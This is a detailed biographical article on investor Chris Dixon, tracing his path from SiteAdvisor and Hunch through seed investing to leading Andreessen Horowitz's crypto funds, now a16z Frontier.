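# Chris Dixon: his career from SiteAdvisor and Hunch to a16z crypto and a16z Frontier

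## Education, early programming jobs and SiteAdvisor, to 2006

Chris Dixon is an American programmer, company founder and venture capitalist. He is managing partner of a16z Frontier, a division of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), according to the firm's biography of him, *Chris Dixon*. He has run the division since 2018, and it was called a16z crypto until October 2026. Earlier he co-founded and sold two internet companies, SiteAdvisor and Hunch.

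A venture capital fund is a pool of outside investors' money that a firm puts into young companies in exchange for a share of them. Much of the money comes from university endowments and pension funds, which can wait about ten years for a result. General partners, the senior members of the firm, choose and oversee the investments. The fund earns its return when a company sells itself to a larger one or lists its shares, but many companies never do either. Putting small sums into a company at its very start is called seed investing if the money comes from a fund and angel investing if it is the investor's own. Dixon told Bye (2009) that a typical round of this kind totaled between $300,000 and $800,000.

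His later career centers on blockchains and tokens. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep under common rules, so that no single company controls it. A token is a unit recorded on a blockchain that people can own and trade, and it may let them vote on how a network is run. In *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*, Dixon gave the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) an example of how the two can be used together. YouTube won over early video makers partly by covering their hosting costs. An open network with no company behind it had no money to do the same. A blockchain program called a "smart contract" can hold tokens itself and pay them out, so in Dixon's view such a network could afford subsidies too.

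### Philosophy and programming

Dixon grew up in Springfield, Ohio, and taught himself to program. Mathews (2022) gives the fullest account of those years in *The unauthorized profile of Chris Dixon, the world's top crypto investor*. Dixon got an Atari 800 in 1982, when he was ten, and persuaded his parents to drive him each month to the Wright-Patterson air base, 35 minutes away, where a group of engineers hosted a meeting for Atari owners. Technical information was hard to find, so he wrote to Atari asking for manuals. Alan Kay, the company's chief scientist, wrote back and sent a box of them. In a 2009 blog post, Dixon gave Kay much of the credit for his lifelong interest in computers.

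Columbia University's *Chris Dixon '96 Joins Andreessen Horowitz as Partner* (2012) puts Dixon in the class of 1996, and his firm's biography lists a BA and an MA in philosophy from Columbia, followed by an MBA from Harvard. Yet he told Cowen that he had been in a graduate program in philosophy and "dropped out". Both accounts can be true if the program was a doctorate, because American philosophy departments commonly award a master's degree partway through one. This is the most likely explanation, but it is an inference, because Dixon did not tell Cowen which degree he had given up.

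He studied analytic philosophy, a mostly English-language tradition that relies on logic and the close study of language. He told Cowen that his favorites included W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson, Robert Nozick, Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke and Nelson Goodman, and for logic, Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell.

Cowen also asked Dixon what from philosophy had stuck with him when he makes investment decisions. Dixon said it was the moves, as in chess, and gave an example from Immanuel Kant. David Hume had held that people know things only through the ideas involved (all bachelors are unmarried) or through observation. Neither justifies believing that the future will resemble the past. The belief isn't true by definition, and pointing out that it has always held so far assumes what it is meant to prove. Kant accepted this, but he started from the premise that we do have knowledge of the world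 and reasoned backwards to what that knowledge requires. He concluded that causality, for instance, must be a precondition of thought.

Neither Cowen nor Dixon was sure that one is allowed to do that. Dixon took "plasticity of thought" and practice in arguing both sides of a question from his years of reading, but he doubted that the reading had given him any conclusions. He did not connect the habit to any particular investment, so his own word is the only evidence that it influenced his record.

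### Arbitrade, Oddcast, DidTheyReadIt and Bessemer

After college, Dixon wrote algorithms for Arbitrade, a high-speed options trading firm. Mathews reports that he did not see the value in finance. At Oddcast, a media technology company, he developed the software for its talking avatars. Daniel Jeffries, who worked with him there, told Mathews that he "never met a more innovative programmer". Dixon, however, described himself to Bye as a "reformed techie" and a mediocre programmer, and he would need better engineers than himself for what he did next.

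As an MBA student, Dixon built an email tracker, DidTheyReadIt, with Alex Rampell, who also later became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Rampell's company began selling it in May 2004. According to *Did you read my e-mail?*, a subscriber paying $50 a year could add ".didtheyreadit.com" to the end of a recipient's address and later find out whether the person had opened the message, for how long and even where. The service inserted a one-pixel image into the email. When the recipient opened the message, the mail program fetched the image from the company's server, which revealed that the message had been opened.

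Spammers had used the same trick for several years, as Princeton CITP's *New Email Spying Tool* (2004) pointed out, and mail programs that blocked remote images already protected their users from it. Selling it to ordinary consumers was new. By the end of June, the French data protection authority had declared the service illegal, according to EDRi's *French privacy authority forbids mail-service* (2004).

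Dixon's first job in venture capital was a junior role as an associate at Bessemer Venture Partners, one of the older American firms. He stayed about two years and worked on three deals, including an early investment in the internet telephone company Skype. "It wasn't the sort of job I enjoy," he said in 2010. At the time, he thought of himself as more an entrepreneur than an investor and did not expect to work full-time in venture capital again, but he returned to it about two years later. He explained in Mixergy's *How SiteAdvisor Went From Startup Vision To A Career-Making Exit* that he wanted to build a lot of software.

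Bessemer's old deal memos did excite Dixon. The firm wrote a memo of about fifteen pages for each deal, with a section on risks, and he compared the risks in old memos with what had happened since. Some investors had identified the exact cause of trouble years ahead, such as Microsoft building an identical product.

### How SiteAdvisor rated the web

Phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to trick people out of passwords and money, took off around 2003. While still at Bessemer, Dixon and a friend wrote a small browser toolbar that warned of phishing sites. They soon wanted it to warn of scams too, and of sites that planted spyware (programs that secretly watch the user) or adware (programs that push advertisements). Dixon told Bye that the big security companies, McAfee and Symantec, concentrated on technical break-ins, while many ordinary users had the simpler problem of not knowing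 which websites were reputable.

Dixon modeled his business plan on a Bessemer memo and included the risks. One was that the threat might go away. Another was that McAfee and Symantec controlled the channels through which consumers got security software, often by ticking a box when ordering a new computer. The technical side was more promising, because a manageable number of websites turned out to account for 99% of traffic.

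Jeremy Levine of Bessemer and the entrepreneur Steve Papa led Dixon to his co-founders, Tom Pinckney and Doug Wyatt. Both were MIT-trained computer scientists, and MIT Technology Review's *Very Spammy!* (2006) credits them with developing the software. Dixon became chief executive. He pitched 30 venture firms, and 28 said no. Bessemer said "maybe" until a friend of Dixon's offered to invest as an angel. It then invested alongside the Boston firm General Catalyst and the angel investor Ron Conway. The financing closed on April 1, 2005.

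The system that Pinckney and Wyatt built worked in five steps:

1. Crawlers, programs that browse the web automatically, went from site to site looking for downloads and sign-up forms.
2. When a crawler found a program, it installed it on a virtual machine, in this case a simulated Windows computer running on a Linux one. The software clicked through the installation prompts and agreed to every license.
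3. The system listed all new files and all changes to the Windows settings. It also recorded network traffic, because adware tends to contact its maker's servers after a delay.
4. Into each form the crawler entered an email address that it used nowhere else. Any mail to that address could then only stem from that one sign-up, and SiteAdvisor counted it and scored how "spammy" it was.
5. From the results the company gave each site a color. Red meant spyware or adware in the downloads, an attack through the browser, or heavy spam. Yellow meant caution, for instance because a site tried to change browser settings. Green meant that the tests had found no significant problem.

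A free plug-in for Internet Explorer and Firefox showed the color in the browser and next to each result on Google, Yahoo and MSN. The marks on search results were not in the business plan. They began as a side experiment and became, by Dixon's account, the most important feature.

Anyone could look up the evidence behind a rating. Datamation described the entry for Galttech.com, a download site with a red rating. The entry listed the adware that came with particular programs, the servers that each one contacted, and a score on a "nuisance meter". Most of the scores were 7 out of 10, and anything above 3 was very bad.

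People still had to settle the doubtful cases. The Register's *Start-up seeks to spin a safer web* reported in February 2006 that Pinckney had told a conference the company looked for the cheapest artificial intelligence for this job and ended up "hiring a bunch of guys in India". Before the launch, Dixon reviewed the ratings of the 10,000 or so most important sites by hand.

### The figures and the objections

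By February 2006 the crawlers had browsed more than 1.6 million websites. According to Naraine (2006), in *SiteAdvisor Finds Billions of Unsafe Web Visits*, by the official launch in early March the company had analyzed over 475,000 downloads and filled in more than 1.3 million forms, on sites that together received over 95% of web traffic. Red sites drew about 5% of all traffic and yellow sites about 2%. Red sites were far more common in some searches, making up 10 of the 18 sites on the first page of Google results for "screensavers".

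The shares of traffic deserve some caution because they came from the company and were lower than its own recent estimate. Weeks earlier, when SiteAdvisor had tested 140,000 downloads, Dixon estimated for Datamation that red sites took 9 or 10% of visits and yellow sites about the same share. Naraine's report doesn't explain the drop. The nearest outside check is a University of Washington survey, mentioned by The Register, which found spyware in one of every 20 programs on the internet. That makes a figure of a few percent believable, although the survey counted programs rather than visits.

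In *SiteAdvisor Study*, Google engineer Matt Cutts questioned the company's definition of a bad site. He was responding to a *Wall Street Journal* article on SiteAdvisor's research, which classed about 2% of regular websites and 3% of search results as "risks or nuisances". Cutts noted that the definition included asking for email addresses. He presented this as a quibble, but it has some merit, because a site could get the same red mark for flooding an inbox as for planting spyware, and someone glancing at search results could not tell which it had done.

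The writer David Weinberger recalled in Joho the Blog's *SiteAdvisor* that the project had first struck him as over-simplified and "ripe for corruption", but he joined its advisory board after a closer look. The company let site owners request a new test and refused payment for changing a rating. Ben Edelman, an adviser to SiteAdvisor, argued that sellers of trust seals, by contrast, earn money for each certificate they issue and nothing for turning a site down. Edelman (2006) used SiteAdvisor's data to examine TRUSTe, the best-known of these sellers, but conceded that the data was not perfect either.

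Dixon admitted to Mixergy that there were false positives, and said errors were inevitable when bots rate millions of sites. He added that some of the companies that complained had since settled cases with the US Federal Trade Commission. A more serious objection arose after McAfee bought the service. A comment under Cutts's post defended Smart PC Solutions, a small software maker with a red rating, and accused McAfee of scaring users away from other companies' products to sell its own. The comment was not impartial, but McAfee was now rating sites that offered competing software, a conflict of interest that SiteAdvisor had not had as an independent company with no antivirus product to sell.

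### Press coverage and the sale to McAfee

Dixon reasoned that most people ask the relative or friend who knows most about computers which security software to use. That person reads technology magazines and websites, whose writers follow a few security researchers. So SiteAdvisor courted the researchers first.

SiteAdvisor's crawlers produced findings that reporters could not easily get elsewhere, and the company turned them into studies for the press. Dixon wrote in 2009 that the studies brought "lots of coverage" and, with it, credibility. An introduction from Conway helped with the *Wall Street Journal*. Mathews found that before the sale, the company's website listed more than 30 articles and sites that had featured it. The method favored striking examples, and "screensavers" was surely one of the worst searches available, but readers could try the tool themselves. The New York investor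 Fred Wilson, who had missed the chance to invest, searched for "free ipod" and reported in AVC's *SiteAdvisor* that red marks appeared on two of the three advertisements above the results and four of the eight beside them.

McAfee announced on April 5, 2006 that it was buying SiteAdvisor, a month after the launch. At the launch, Dixon had accused traditional security firms of leaving "a big hole in consumers' Web safety armor", according to Network Computing's *McAfee Buys Search-Warning SiteAdvisor* (2006). When the sale was announced, he said he could not think of a better partner than McAfee.

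Naraine (2006) reported in *McAfee Gobbles Up Web Ratings Security Startup* that the companies did not release the price. McAfee soon had to disclose it in a quarterly filing, which Eckelberry quotes in *Oh, and while we're on the subject of SiteAdvisor*. The price was about $60.8 million in cash to the shareholders, plus $9.3 million over two years to employees and advisers who met their service obligations, or roughly $70 million in total. Dixon later told Mixergy that it was probably $74 million, but he was not sure, and the filing is the better evidence.

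Dixon has been open about the lucky timing of the sale. Microsoft's imminent entry into the antivirus market had depressed the share prices of McAfee and Symantec, and Wall Street analysts were urging both companies to innovate. Rival offers roughly doubled the first price. Dixon favoured selling partly because a success would make investors willing to back him again. Start-ups without revenue are also valued on their promise, and he reckoned that SiteAdvisor would have needed about four years of actual business to be worth as much again. His investors were less eager to sell, though they made about ten times their money.

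He then had to stay at McAfee for 15 months. The company wanted his engineers' work but had little for him to do, and he told Mixergy that it was the worst year of his career. He spent part of it helping and investing in friends' start-ups.

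## Hunch, seed investing and Founder Collective, 2007 to 2012

Dixon's second company, Hunch, started as a website that helped people make decisions and ended up as a recommendation system inside eBay. VentureBeat dates its start to 2007 and Mathews to 2009, probably because they are referring to different events. Dixon's 15 months at McAfee ended in 2007, so he could have started the company that year, but outsiders first saw Hunch in an invitation-only preview in March 2009. Fewer than 200 people had used the site by then, according to an announcement quoted by Gruber (2009). It opened to everyone on June 15, 2009.

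Caterina Fake, the best known of the four co-founders, made the announcement. She had earlier co-founded the photo-sharing site Flickr and sold it to Yahoo. Xconomy's *A Hunky-Dory Week at Hunch* lists her as chief product officer and Dixon as chief executive. The other co-founders were Tom Pinckney, from SiteAdvisor, and Matt Gattis. General Catalyst provided most of the first $2 million, and Bessemer also invested. Both firms had backed SiteAdvisor.

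### Decision trees and odd questions

A visitor to Hunch chose a topic and answered up to ten multiple-choice questions about it. In *Interview with Caterina Fake* (2009), Fake gave Sanders, Nelson and Kennedy the example of choosing a college. The visitor answered questions much like a guidance counselor's, first about their intended major, then about whether they preferred a large state college or a private one, and so on. Each answer led down one branch of a "decision tree" until a short list of colleges remained.

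Users wrote the trees themselves. Fake had expected fewer than 5% of them to try, because writing one was fairly hard, but about 20% did during the preview. The site had 2,500 topics by the time the preview ended.

A decision tree on its own gives the same result to everyone who picks the same answers. Hunch therefore also asked people about themselves, under the heading "Teach Hunch About You", with questions such as whether they had ever written a poem that wasn't for school or thought alien abductions were real. The software then looked for correlations between these answers and people's preferences. According to Information Today's *Hunch* (2009), it found that people who had broken an arm or a leg were more likely to prefer the football game Madden NFL 2009 to the whimsical Katamari Damacy, and that people who liked to dance were more likely to like a Mac.

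Hunch kept its algorithm secret, but invented numbers can illustrate the principle. Suppose 1,000 users have said whether they like to dance and whether they prefer a Mac or a PC. Of the 400 who like to dance, 240 (60%) prefer a Mac, as do 240 (40%) of the other 600. Before a new user answers any questions, the best estimate of the chance that she prefers a Mac is 480 in 1,000, or 48%. If she says she likes to dance, the estimate rises to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Now suppose that, among dancers and non-dancers alike, people who prefer a Mac are 1.5 times as likely to live in a city as people who prefer a PC. Learning that she lives in a city multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. A system like this needs many answers because each one usually changes the estimate only a little.

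The software also had to work out which questions were worth asking. Fake told Xconomy about a topic for recommending young adult novels whose author had included the question "Have you ever read a young adult novel before?" The answers did nothing to improve the recommendations, and she expected the software to drop the question in time. Another algorithm estimated how much a topic depended on taste. For example, a punk rocker and a suburban housewife might well own the same television but would read different magazines.

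### From decisions to a map of tastes

The personal questions turned out to matter more than the trees. In March 2010 Hunch released a game that used a person's Twitter account to predict how they would answer its questions. In *New Toys from Hunch*, Tunkelang (2010) praised the data mining but found the data "a bit sparse". In a reply under the post, someone evidently from the company called such releases "mainly 'stunts'" and promised more practical uses of a "taste graph".

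*Taste graph fürs Web* quotes Fake's definition of the term. The aim was to map every person on the web to every "entity" on the web, whether a hotel, a tennis racket or a poet, and to record how much the person would like it. By then Hunch had some data from its users, who had answered nearly 50 million questions in less than a year, according to *Hunch Takes $12 Million From Khosla Ventures*. The new funding round valued the company at $52 million.

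Hunch's redesign in the summer of 2010 put recommendations first and moved the decision trees into the background. Technologizer's *Hunch Tries Again* (2010) criticized the results. Hunch suggested that the reviewer visit London and Tokyo, try pizza, and apply for a credit card for college students, without knowing whether he was a student. He thought it would do better to ask him about travel, credit cards and dinner. Another journalist replied that his own travel suggestions had been quite different, mostly in the Caribbean and Latin America, so Hunch did vary its suggestions between users, at least to some extent.

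Hunch also began supplying recommendations to other companies. *Lesenswerte Artikel 16. September 2010* (2010) mentions seven initial partners, including BuzzFeed and Gifts.com. Until then, Hunch had planned to earn commissions from online shops when users bought products it recommended. In January 2011 the company replaced the topic questions with tags.

Dixon described the finished system after the sale, in an eBay interview titled *Chris Dixon Has a Hunch … and It’s a Good One*. The taste graph covered about 500 million people and 200 million items, with 30 billion connections between them. That is about 60 connections per person, and fewer than one in three million of the possible pairs, so Hunch had to predict the rest. To do this quickly, it reduced each person's tastes to 50 numbers, which Dixon compared to a fingerprint. Systems like this usually give each item a matching set of numbers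 and multiply the two sets together to estimate how well the person and item fit. Dixon did not say whether Hunch did exactly that.

Most of those 500 million people cannot have signed up, since the site had about 1.2 million visitors in February 2010. Silicon Republic's *eBay acquires recommendation engine Hunch.com* (2011) lists the signals Hunch drew on: social networks, whom people followed, and the answers to its own questions. Dixon defended Hunch on privacy by describing a "transparent social contract" under which users told Hunch about themselves, got good recommendations in return and could easily delete their data. That defense is weakened because people whom Hunch profiled from public signals, without their ever visiting the site, had not agreed to any such contract.

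### The sale to eBay

At Hunch's launch, Dixon told Information Today that the founders had all sold companies before and were "very intent" on keeping this one independent. Fake left at the end of 2010, and on November 21, 2011, eBay announced that it had bought Hunch, without disclosing the price. *eBay buys recommendation service Hunch* (2011) attributes the usual figure of $80 million to the technology journalist Michael Arrington. Mathews gives the same amount and interviewed Ron Conway, who helped negotiate the terms, so it is probably about right. It was roughly one and a half times the 2010 valuation, a decent result for a site that, according to Silicon UK, "failed to break free into the mainstream".

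Dixon ran eBay's New York office and worked on the company's recommendations with about 20 people from Hunch and about 50 eBay data scientists. He hoped to suggest purchases that were not obvious and to show sellers profiles of their customers. He left within about a year, and the Hunch website closed in March 2014.

Dixon now sees Hunch as an AI company he built too early. Schwartz (2024) reports in *Chris Dixon, the philosopher king of crypto* that he sold it because the technology was "subpar", and a 2025 podcast page from a16z calls it "an early machine learning company". That description is fair, since learning to predict preferences from data is machine learning. But bad timing explains only part of what went wrong, because Hunch could easily have asked the Technologizer reviewer in 2010 whether he was a student.

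### Angel investing

While building Hunch, Dixon also invested his own money in other companies. His first attempt failed. He told Semil Shah in *Sunday Conversation #6* (2013) that after selling SiteAdvisor he asked Conway how to become an angel investor. Conway gave him a list of companies, and he flew to California to meet two of them, including Mint, a personal finance website. Dixon offered to invest on the spot, but Mint's founder, Aaron Patzer, had more investors than he needed and saw little use for one whose experience was in security software. Mathews dates the trip to 2008. Dixon's account suggests 2006 or soon after, which fits better with his remark to Shah that he had been an angel investor for seven years.

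Dixon concluded that choosing good companies was not enough, because the good ones could choose their investors. Conway advised him to invest where he could, work hard for those founders, and let the next founder call them for a reference. Dixon compared this to reaching a new level in a video game. Patzer remembers the refusal a little differently. He told Mathews that about 50 investors had turned him down before one firm said yes and the round filled within weeks. If Dixon had called a month earlier, he would have been welcome. So the refusal may have had more to do with timing than with reputation, though Dixon's lesson could still be a good one.

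Dixon promised founders help with their next round of financing, introduced them to large companies, and talked to engineers they were trying to hire. He kept even strong opinions about their products to himself. He argued that investors see many companies but none of them closely, and that founders tend to give too much weight to a board member's remarks. He also preferred to invest alongside professional investors, who were used to companies getting into trouble. Casual investors sometimes panicked and, at worst, sued.

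By November 2012 he had invested early in about 50 companies, according to WRAL TechWire. They included:

- Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site
- Pinterest, where people collect and share pictures
- Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers
- Dropbox, for storing files online
- Foursquare, an app for "checking in" at places
- Codecademy, which teaches programming

The list is impressive, but lists of winners leave out the failures, and some mix different kinds of investment. Skype often appears among his successes, but he worked on Bessemer's investment in it as an employee. Capital Allocators' *The Future of Blockchain at a16z* includes Uber, but Eric Paley, one of his partners at a seed fund, led that investment, according to The Boston Globe's *Eric Paley* (2022).

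### Founder Collective

Dixon announced the seed fund, Founder Collective, on his blog in November 2009. Four of its founders, Dixon, Paley, David Frankel and Micah Rosenbloom, were classmates at Harvard Business School, according to Xconomy's *Founder Collective, Seed-Stage Fund, Betting on Surging NYC Tech Startup Scene* (2011). They had been backing one another for years. Frankel put early money into SiteAdvisor, Hunch and Brontes, the dental imaging company that Paley and Rosenbloom started. Fortune's *Scott Belsky founder of Behance joins Founder Collective* (2014) names three more founders, Mark Gerson, Zach Klein and Bill Trenchard. Fake also belonged to the group.

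The first fund held about $40 million. Paley told McBride (2009), in *Founder Collective*, that it usually invested between $50,000 and $1 million in a company, and only at the seed stage. By then it had invested in about ten companies, including a seller of affordable art prints and a firm that kept advertisements off unsuitable web pages. The founders expected to invest mainly on the East Coast, especially in New York.

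The fund was small on purpose. Dixon was then a loud public critic of billion-dollar funds, and Paley made much of the case against them in an interview with Xconomy. A large fund wants to put $10 million or more into each company, even one that does not need it, and the founders give up more of their ownership as a result. Large funds also need large exits. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a company that gets an offer of $50 million. Its $5 million share would be an eighth of a $40 million fund but only half a percent of a $1 billion one, so the larger fund has good reason to push the founders to refuse the offer. Dixon wrote that his fund was "happy with smaller exits" if that was what the founder wanted, as Roush reported in *Founder Collective Debuts with $40M*.

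Investing only at the seed stage removed another conflict. Investors who plan to buy more shares in the next round want a low price, but seed-only investors have finished buying and, like the founders, want a higher one.

Paley was talking about businesses that could get by on little money. A large fund may be better for a company that must build a factory or survive years without revenue, since it may need far more than a seed fund can offer. Dixon himself joined Andreessen Horowitz, which had raised $2.7 billion, at the end of 2012.

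Dixon's part in Founder Collective was limited from the start because he was running Hunch full-time. Paley and Frankel were the managing partners. An investor who later hoped for a place in its third fund wrote in the blog post *Founder Collective* that the first fund might go down in the history of venture capital and had already paid back a meaningful amount of cash. Even allowing for flattery, that suggests the fund did very well, but several people share the credit. Dixon told Shah that investing in start-ups was really a full-time job and that he was not sure doing it part-time had always been a good idea.

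### The blog: toys, hills and Twitter

Dixon began blogging regularly in 2009 and became widely read among founders and investors. His best-known argument is that "the next big thing will start out looking like a toy". Techdirt's *The Next Big Innovation Will Start Out Looking Like A Toy* discussed it on January 4, 2010.

The full post, which appears on his blog page *The next twenty years are going to make this last twenty years*, builds on the business scholar Clayton Christensen's observation that technologies tend to improve faster than people's needs grow. A new product can therefore be too weak for serious use at first and good enough a few years later. Established companies miss such products because they judge them as they are today. The first telephones carried a voice only a mile or two, and Western Union, which sold telegraph services to businesses and railroads, declined to buy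 the invention.

Dixon thought that only some toys had a future, and that the ones to look for were those that would improve through outside forces, such as cheaper chips and faster connections, as well as their designers' work. In social software, the strongest force was the users. Wikipedia looked like a toy in 2001, but its good editors improved it faster than vandals could damage it.

This is a useful warning against dismissing things too quickly, but it is much less useful for picking winners. Hunch fits the description well. It asked people whether they liked the smell of Play-Doh and was supposed to improve with every answer, but it never caught on with the general public. In another post, Dixon admitted how hard it was to tell which products would spread beyond enthusiasts. He had been wrong about Twitter a year earlier, and he had "no idea" whether ordinary people wanted to check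 in to locations, the purpose of Foursquare.

"Climbing the Wrong Hill", a post by Dixon, compared choosing a career to a problem in computer science. A program that looks for the highest point in a landscape by always walking uphill will get stuck on whichever hill it starts on, even if another is higher. Better programs try several random places before settling on a climb. Dixon thought young people should explore in the same way before committing to a career. He kept meeting employees of large companies who wanted to run a start-up in ten years but were about to accept a promotion that wouldn't bring them closer to that goal.

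Dixon warned about Twitter in October 2009. Lashinsky reported that month in *Twitter hits 'tweenhood* (2009) that the company had 55 million users and no business model, and its co-founder Evan Williams said that generating cash was not necessarily the highest priority. Twitter let outside developers use its data through an open interface (API) and even build apps that competed with its own. Dixon saw that this helped Twitter grow, because every good outside app made the service more useful. But he wrote that "Twitter isn't really open" and that at some point it would have to make a lot of money to justify its valuation. He feared that it would then cut the developers off. He took the same risk himself five months later, when Hunch released its own Twitter game.

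He was right. Twitter started buying some outside apps and shutting others down, and by September 2012 it was well on its way to reversing its early openness. Developers who had helped make the service popular now depended on a company that wanted their users for its own advertising business.

It is less certain that Twitter had to retreat from openness. Fred Wilson, who had invested in Twitter, argued in AVC's *Does Open Conflict With Making Money?* that a company could make more money by staying open, though it would take imagination and a well-designed relationship with the rest of the internet. Twitter's retreat doesn't settle the question, because it shows only what one company chose to do under pressure to earn money. Dixon had predicted that choice three years ahead, and the danger of building on a network that someone else controls became a central theme of his later work on blockchains.

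## Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto funds, 2013 to 2023

Andreessen Horowitz confirmed on November 19, 2012 that Dixon would become its seventh general partner, and he started in January 2013. He told Primack (2012), in *Chris Dixon joining Andreessen Horowitz… in Silicon Valley*, that he had wrestled with the decision. He decided to join after noticing that he went to bed thinking about industry trends rather than a new company of his own. He kept his angel investments but would make new investments only through the firm.

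Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had founded the firm in 2009, read Dixon's blog, and he had sat in on their partner meetings for a few months. Andreessen told WRAL TechWire that a successful angel investor has "proven they can do it without money", because the money is the easy part.

Dixon had loudly criticized billion-dollar funds before he joined one of the largest. In a 2013 answer quoted by Mathews, he said he had objected to the old habits of a business in which a few firms controlled scarce capital and "a little bit of arrogance" had crept in. He said Andreessen Horowitz was different because entrepreneurs had started it and about 65 employees worked on helping its companies. He thus answered the complaint about arrogance, but not the complaint that large funds need large exits. He told Schwartz that he would only have joined a venture firm to "level up" and work out what the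 next computing movement was.

### Headsets, drones and bitcoin

In *a16z Frontier* (2026), Dixon described two themes he had pursued from 2013. One was new computing devices. The growth of smartphones had made cameras, sensors and chips better and cheaper, so other machines could use them. He led the firm's investment in Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets that Facebook agreed to buy in 2014, and backed the drone companies Skydio and Zipline. He did not mention Airware, another drone company he had backed, which folded in 2018.

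The other theme was crypto. In 2013 Dixon wrote that the best guide to future technology was what the smartest people did on weekends, and he counted "mathematically-based cryptocurrencies" among their hobbies. According to CoinDesk (2013), he said of bitcoin that spring, "I believe in it." He had also bought some.

In a blog post quoted in Business Insider's *Andreessen Horowitz VC Chris Dixon Defends Bitcoin* (2014), Dixon traced his interest in bitcoin partly to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. He called himself "a lifelong Democrat", although many people saw bitcoin as a libertarian cause. He also argued that bitcoin could help online merchants, who work on thin margins, by making payments cheaper. In *Tech Entrepreneur & Investor Chris Dixon Explains* (2014), he said it could become "a protocol for money", a common standard on which others could build new services.

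In December 2013 Dixon led a $25 million funding round for Coinbase, a company that let people buy, store and spend bitcoin. Andreessen Horowitz put in about $20 million, according to Fortune (2013), and Dixon joined the board. He said a recent Senate hearing where officials discussed bitcoin had influenced the timing. That year he also led the firm's investment in Ripple Labs, a payments network that later fought the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in court for years over whether its token sales had been illegal.

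Coinbase became the most important investment of Dixon's career. Its co-founder Brian Armstrong told Konrad (2022) that Andreessen Horowitz was the only firm to take part in every later round, including one at a reduced valuation. Konrad's *The new king of venture capital, a16z partner Chris Dixon* reports that the firm's stake had grown to nearly 30 million shares, about 15% of the company, when Coinbase listed in April 2021. The stake was worth about $10 billion at the end of the first trading day, roughly 60 times what the firm had paid. A year later the share price had halved.

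### From Bitcoin to Ethereum

Dixon had expected Bitcoin's developers to add features that would let other people write software on it, but they never did. In 2016 the developers were arguing over whether Bitcoin should become a platform for commercial applications or remain a digital currency, which frustrated him, according to Weinberg (2022) in *No one is more confident than Dixon*.

By then there was an alternative in Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015 to run other people's programs. In 2017 Dixon told friends that he was going all in on crypto. Prices also rose hugely that year, so it is hard to tell how much of his conversion was due to Ethereum and how much to the boom.

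In his 2020 talk *What Are Blockchains, and What Are They Good for?*, Dixon compared Bitcoin to single-purpose machines like the Wang word processor and the BlackBerry. He compared Ethereum to the iPhone, a general-purpose machine that outside developers could use for things its makers had not thought of.

He was right about Ethereum, on which developers built exchanges, lending services and games. He was mistaken about Bitcoin, which had still not become the software platform he had hoped for by December 2024, but it was not a bad investment. Its price passed $100,000 that month, as he had predicted in early 2014 that it someday would.

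### The thesis of 2018

*Why decentralization matters* (2018) set out Dixon's reasons for investing. It extended his 2009 warning about Twitter, and argued that all internet platforms owned by companies follow a predictable life cycle. At first a platform does everything it can to attract users, developers and businesses. Once nearly everyone has joined, the easiest way to keep growing is to take more data from users and more of the audiences and profits from businesses. His other examples included Facebook's treatment of the games company Zynga. He had seen the same thing happen as a board member of BuzzFeed, whose growth suffered when Facebook changed its algorithms.

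A blockchain network was supposed to prevent this. Its rules are written in open code, and Dixon explained in the 2020 talk that the computers keeping the record in effect vote on each new block, which makes the rules hard to change quietly. An old Google motto, "Don't be evil", becomes "Can't be evil". Token holders who lose a vote can sell their tokens or fork the network, which means copying its code to start a rival with different rules.

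Very few new open protocols had caught on since the early 1990s. Dixon thought this was because nobody paid people to build and maintain them. Tokens could pay for that work and would gain value if the network grew.

The life cycle fits the cases he chose, but the threat of forking is weaker than it sounds, because a copy of the code does not come with the users who make a large network valuable. He also cited Wikipedia's victory over Microsoft's encyclopedia Encarta as evidence that open systems start out worse and improve faster. Wikipedia's volunteers built it without tokens, though, so the example supports openness but provides little evidence about whether tokens help.

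Dixon conceded that blockchains were still too slow to challenge the big platforms. He expected progress to come in waves, in which rising prices attract attention, which brings new ideas and start-ups, whose work leads to the next rise. He based this on only three waves between 2010 and 2019, but the pattern gave him a reason to keep investing when prices fell.

### Four funds in four years

Andreessen Horowitz announced a16z crypto on June 25, 2018. Dixon led it with Katie Haun, a former federal prosecutor whom he had met on Coinbase's board. Mathews also counts Ali Yahya as a founder of the team. Yahya had become the first person to work on it full-time in 2017, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops ‘crypto’ from name of blockchain fund*.

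The separate fund avoided a legal limit on buying tokens. US rules exempt venture capital firms from full registration as investment advisers only if they mostly buy shares in private companies. Dixon told Hackett (2018), in *Andreessen Horowitz Pours $300 Million into Crypto Fund*, that the main fund was running into this limit. The new fund registered, as a hedge fund would, so it could buy as many tokens as it liked. It also let the firm's investors choose whether to take the extra risk.

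Early reports gave the fund's size as $300 million, a figure that still turns up. The firm's launch post, a16z (2018), now gives $350 million, and Fortune has corrected its own figure to match. Three more funds followed:

- $515 million in the spring of 2020
- $2.2 billion about a year later
- $4.5 billion in May 2022, which Blockworks' *Andreessen Horowitz Launches Largest Crypto Fund Ever With $4.5B* called the largest crypto venture fund ever

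The first four crypto funds raised about $7.6 billion in total, and a fifth followed in 2026. Haun left before the fourth fund closed and started her own firm, in which Andreessen Horowitz invested.

Arianna Simpson, a general partner, told Mathews that most of the deals were token purchases, although the firm also bought shares. Dixon's own investments included the blockchain Avalanche and Dapper Labs, which made digital collectibles. He also led the investment in Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a program on a blockchain and lets people trade tokens without first handing them to a company.

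Owning tokens brought risks that ordinary venture funds don't have. Whoever holds the secret key to a token controls it, and for some of the funds, only certain staff had access to the keys. The firm warned in its SEC filings that if the keys were lost and its recovery plan failed, investors could lose everything.

Dixon's conviction about crypto helped him win deals. The founders of Anchorage Digital, a company that stores crypto for institutions, had hoped for money from Sequoia Capital, which had backed a former employer of one founder. Co-founder Diogo Mónica told Weinberg that Sequoia, unlike Dixon, did not have enough "crypto faith".

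### What the funds have returned

*Forbes* put Dixon first on its 2022 Midas List, an annual ranking of venture investors, mainly because of Coinbase. A source told Konrad that the first crypto fund had turned its $350 million into $6 billion by the end of 2021, a return of 17.7 times. That figure combined money already paid out with the estimated value of the fund's remaining holdings.

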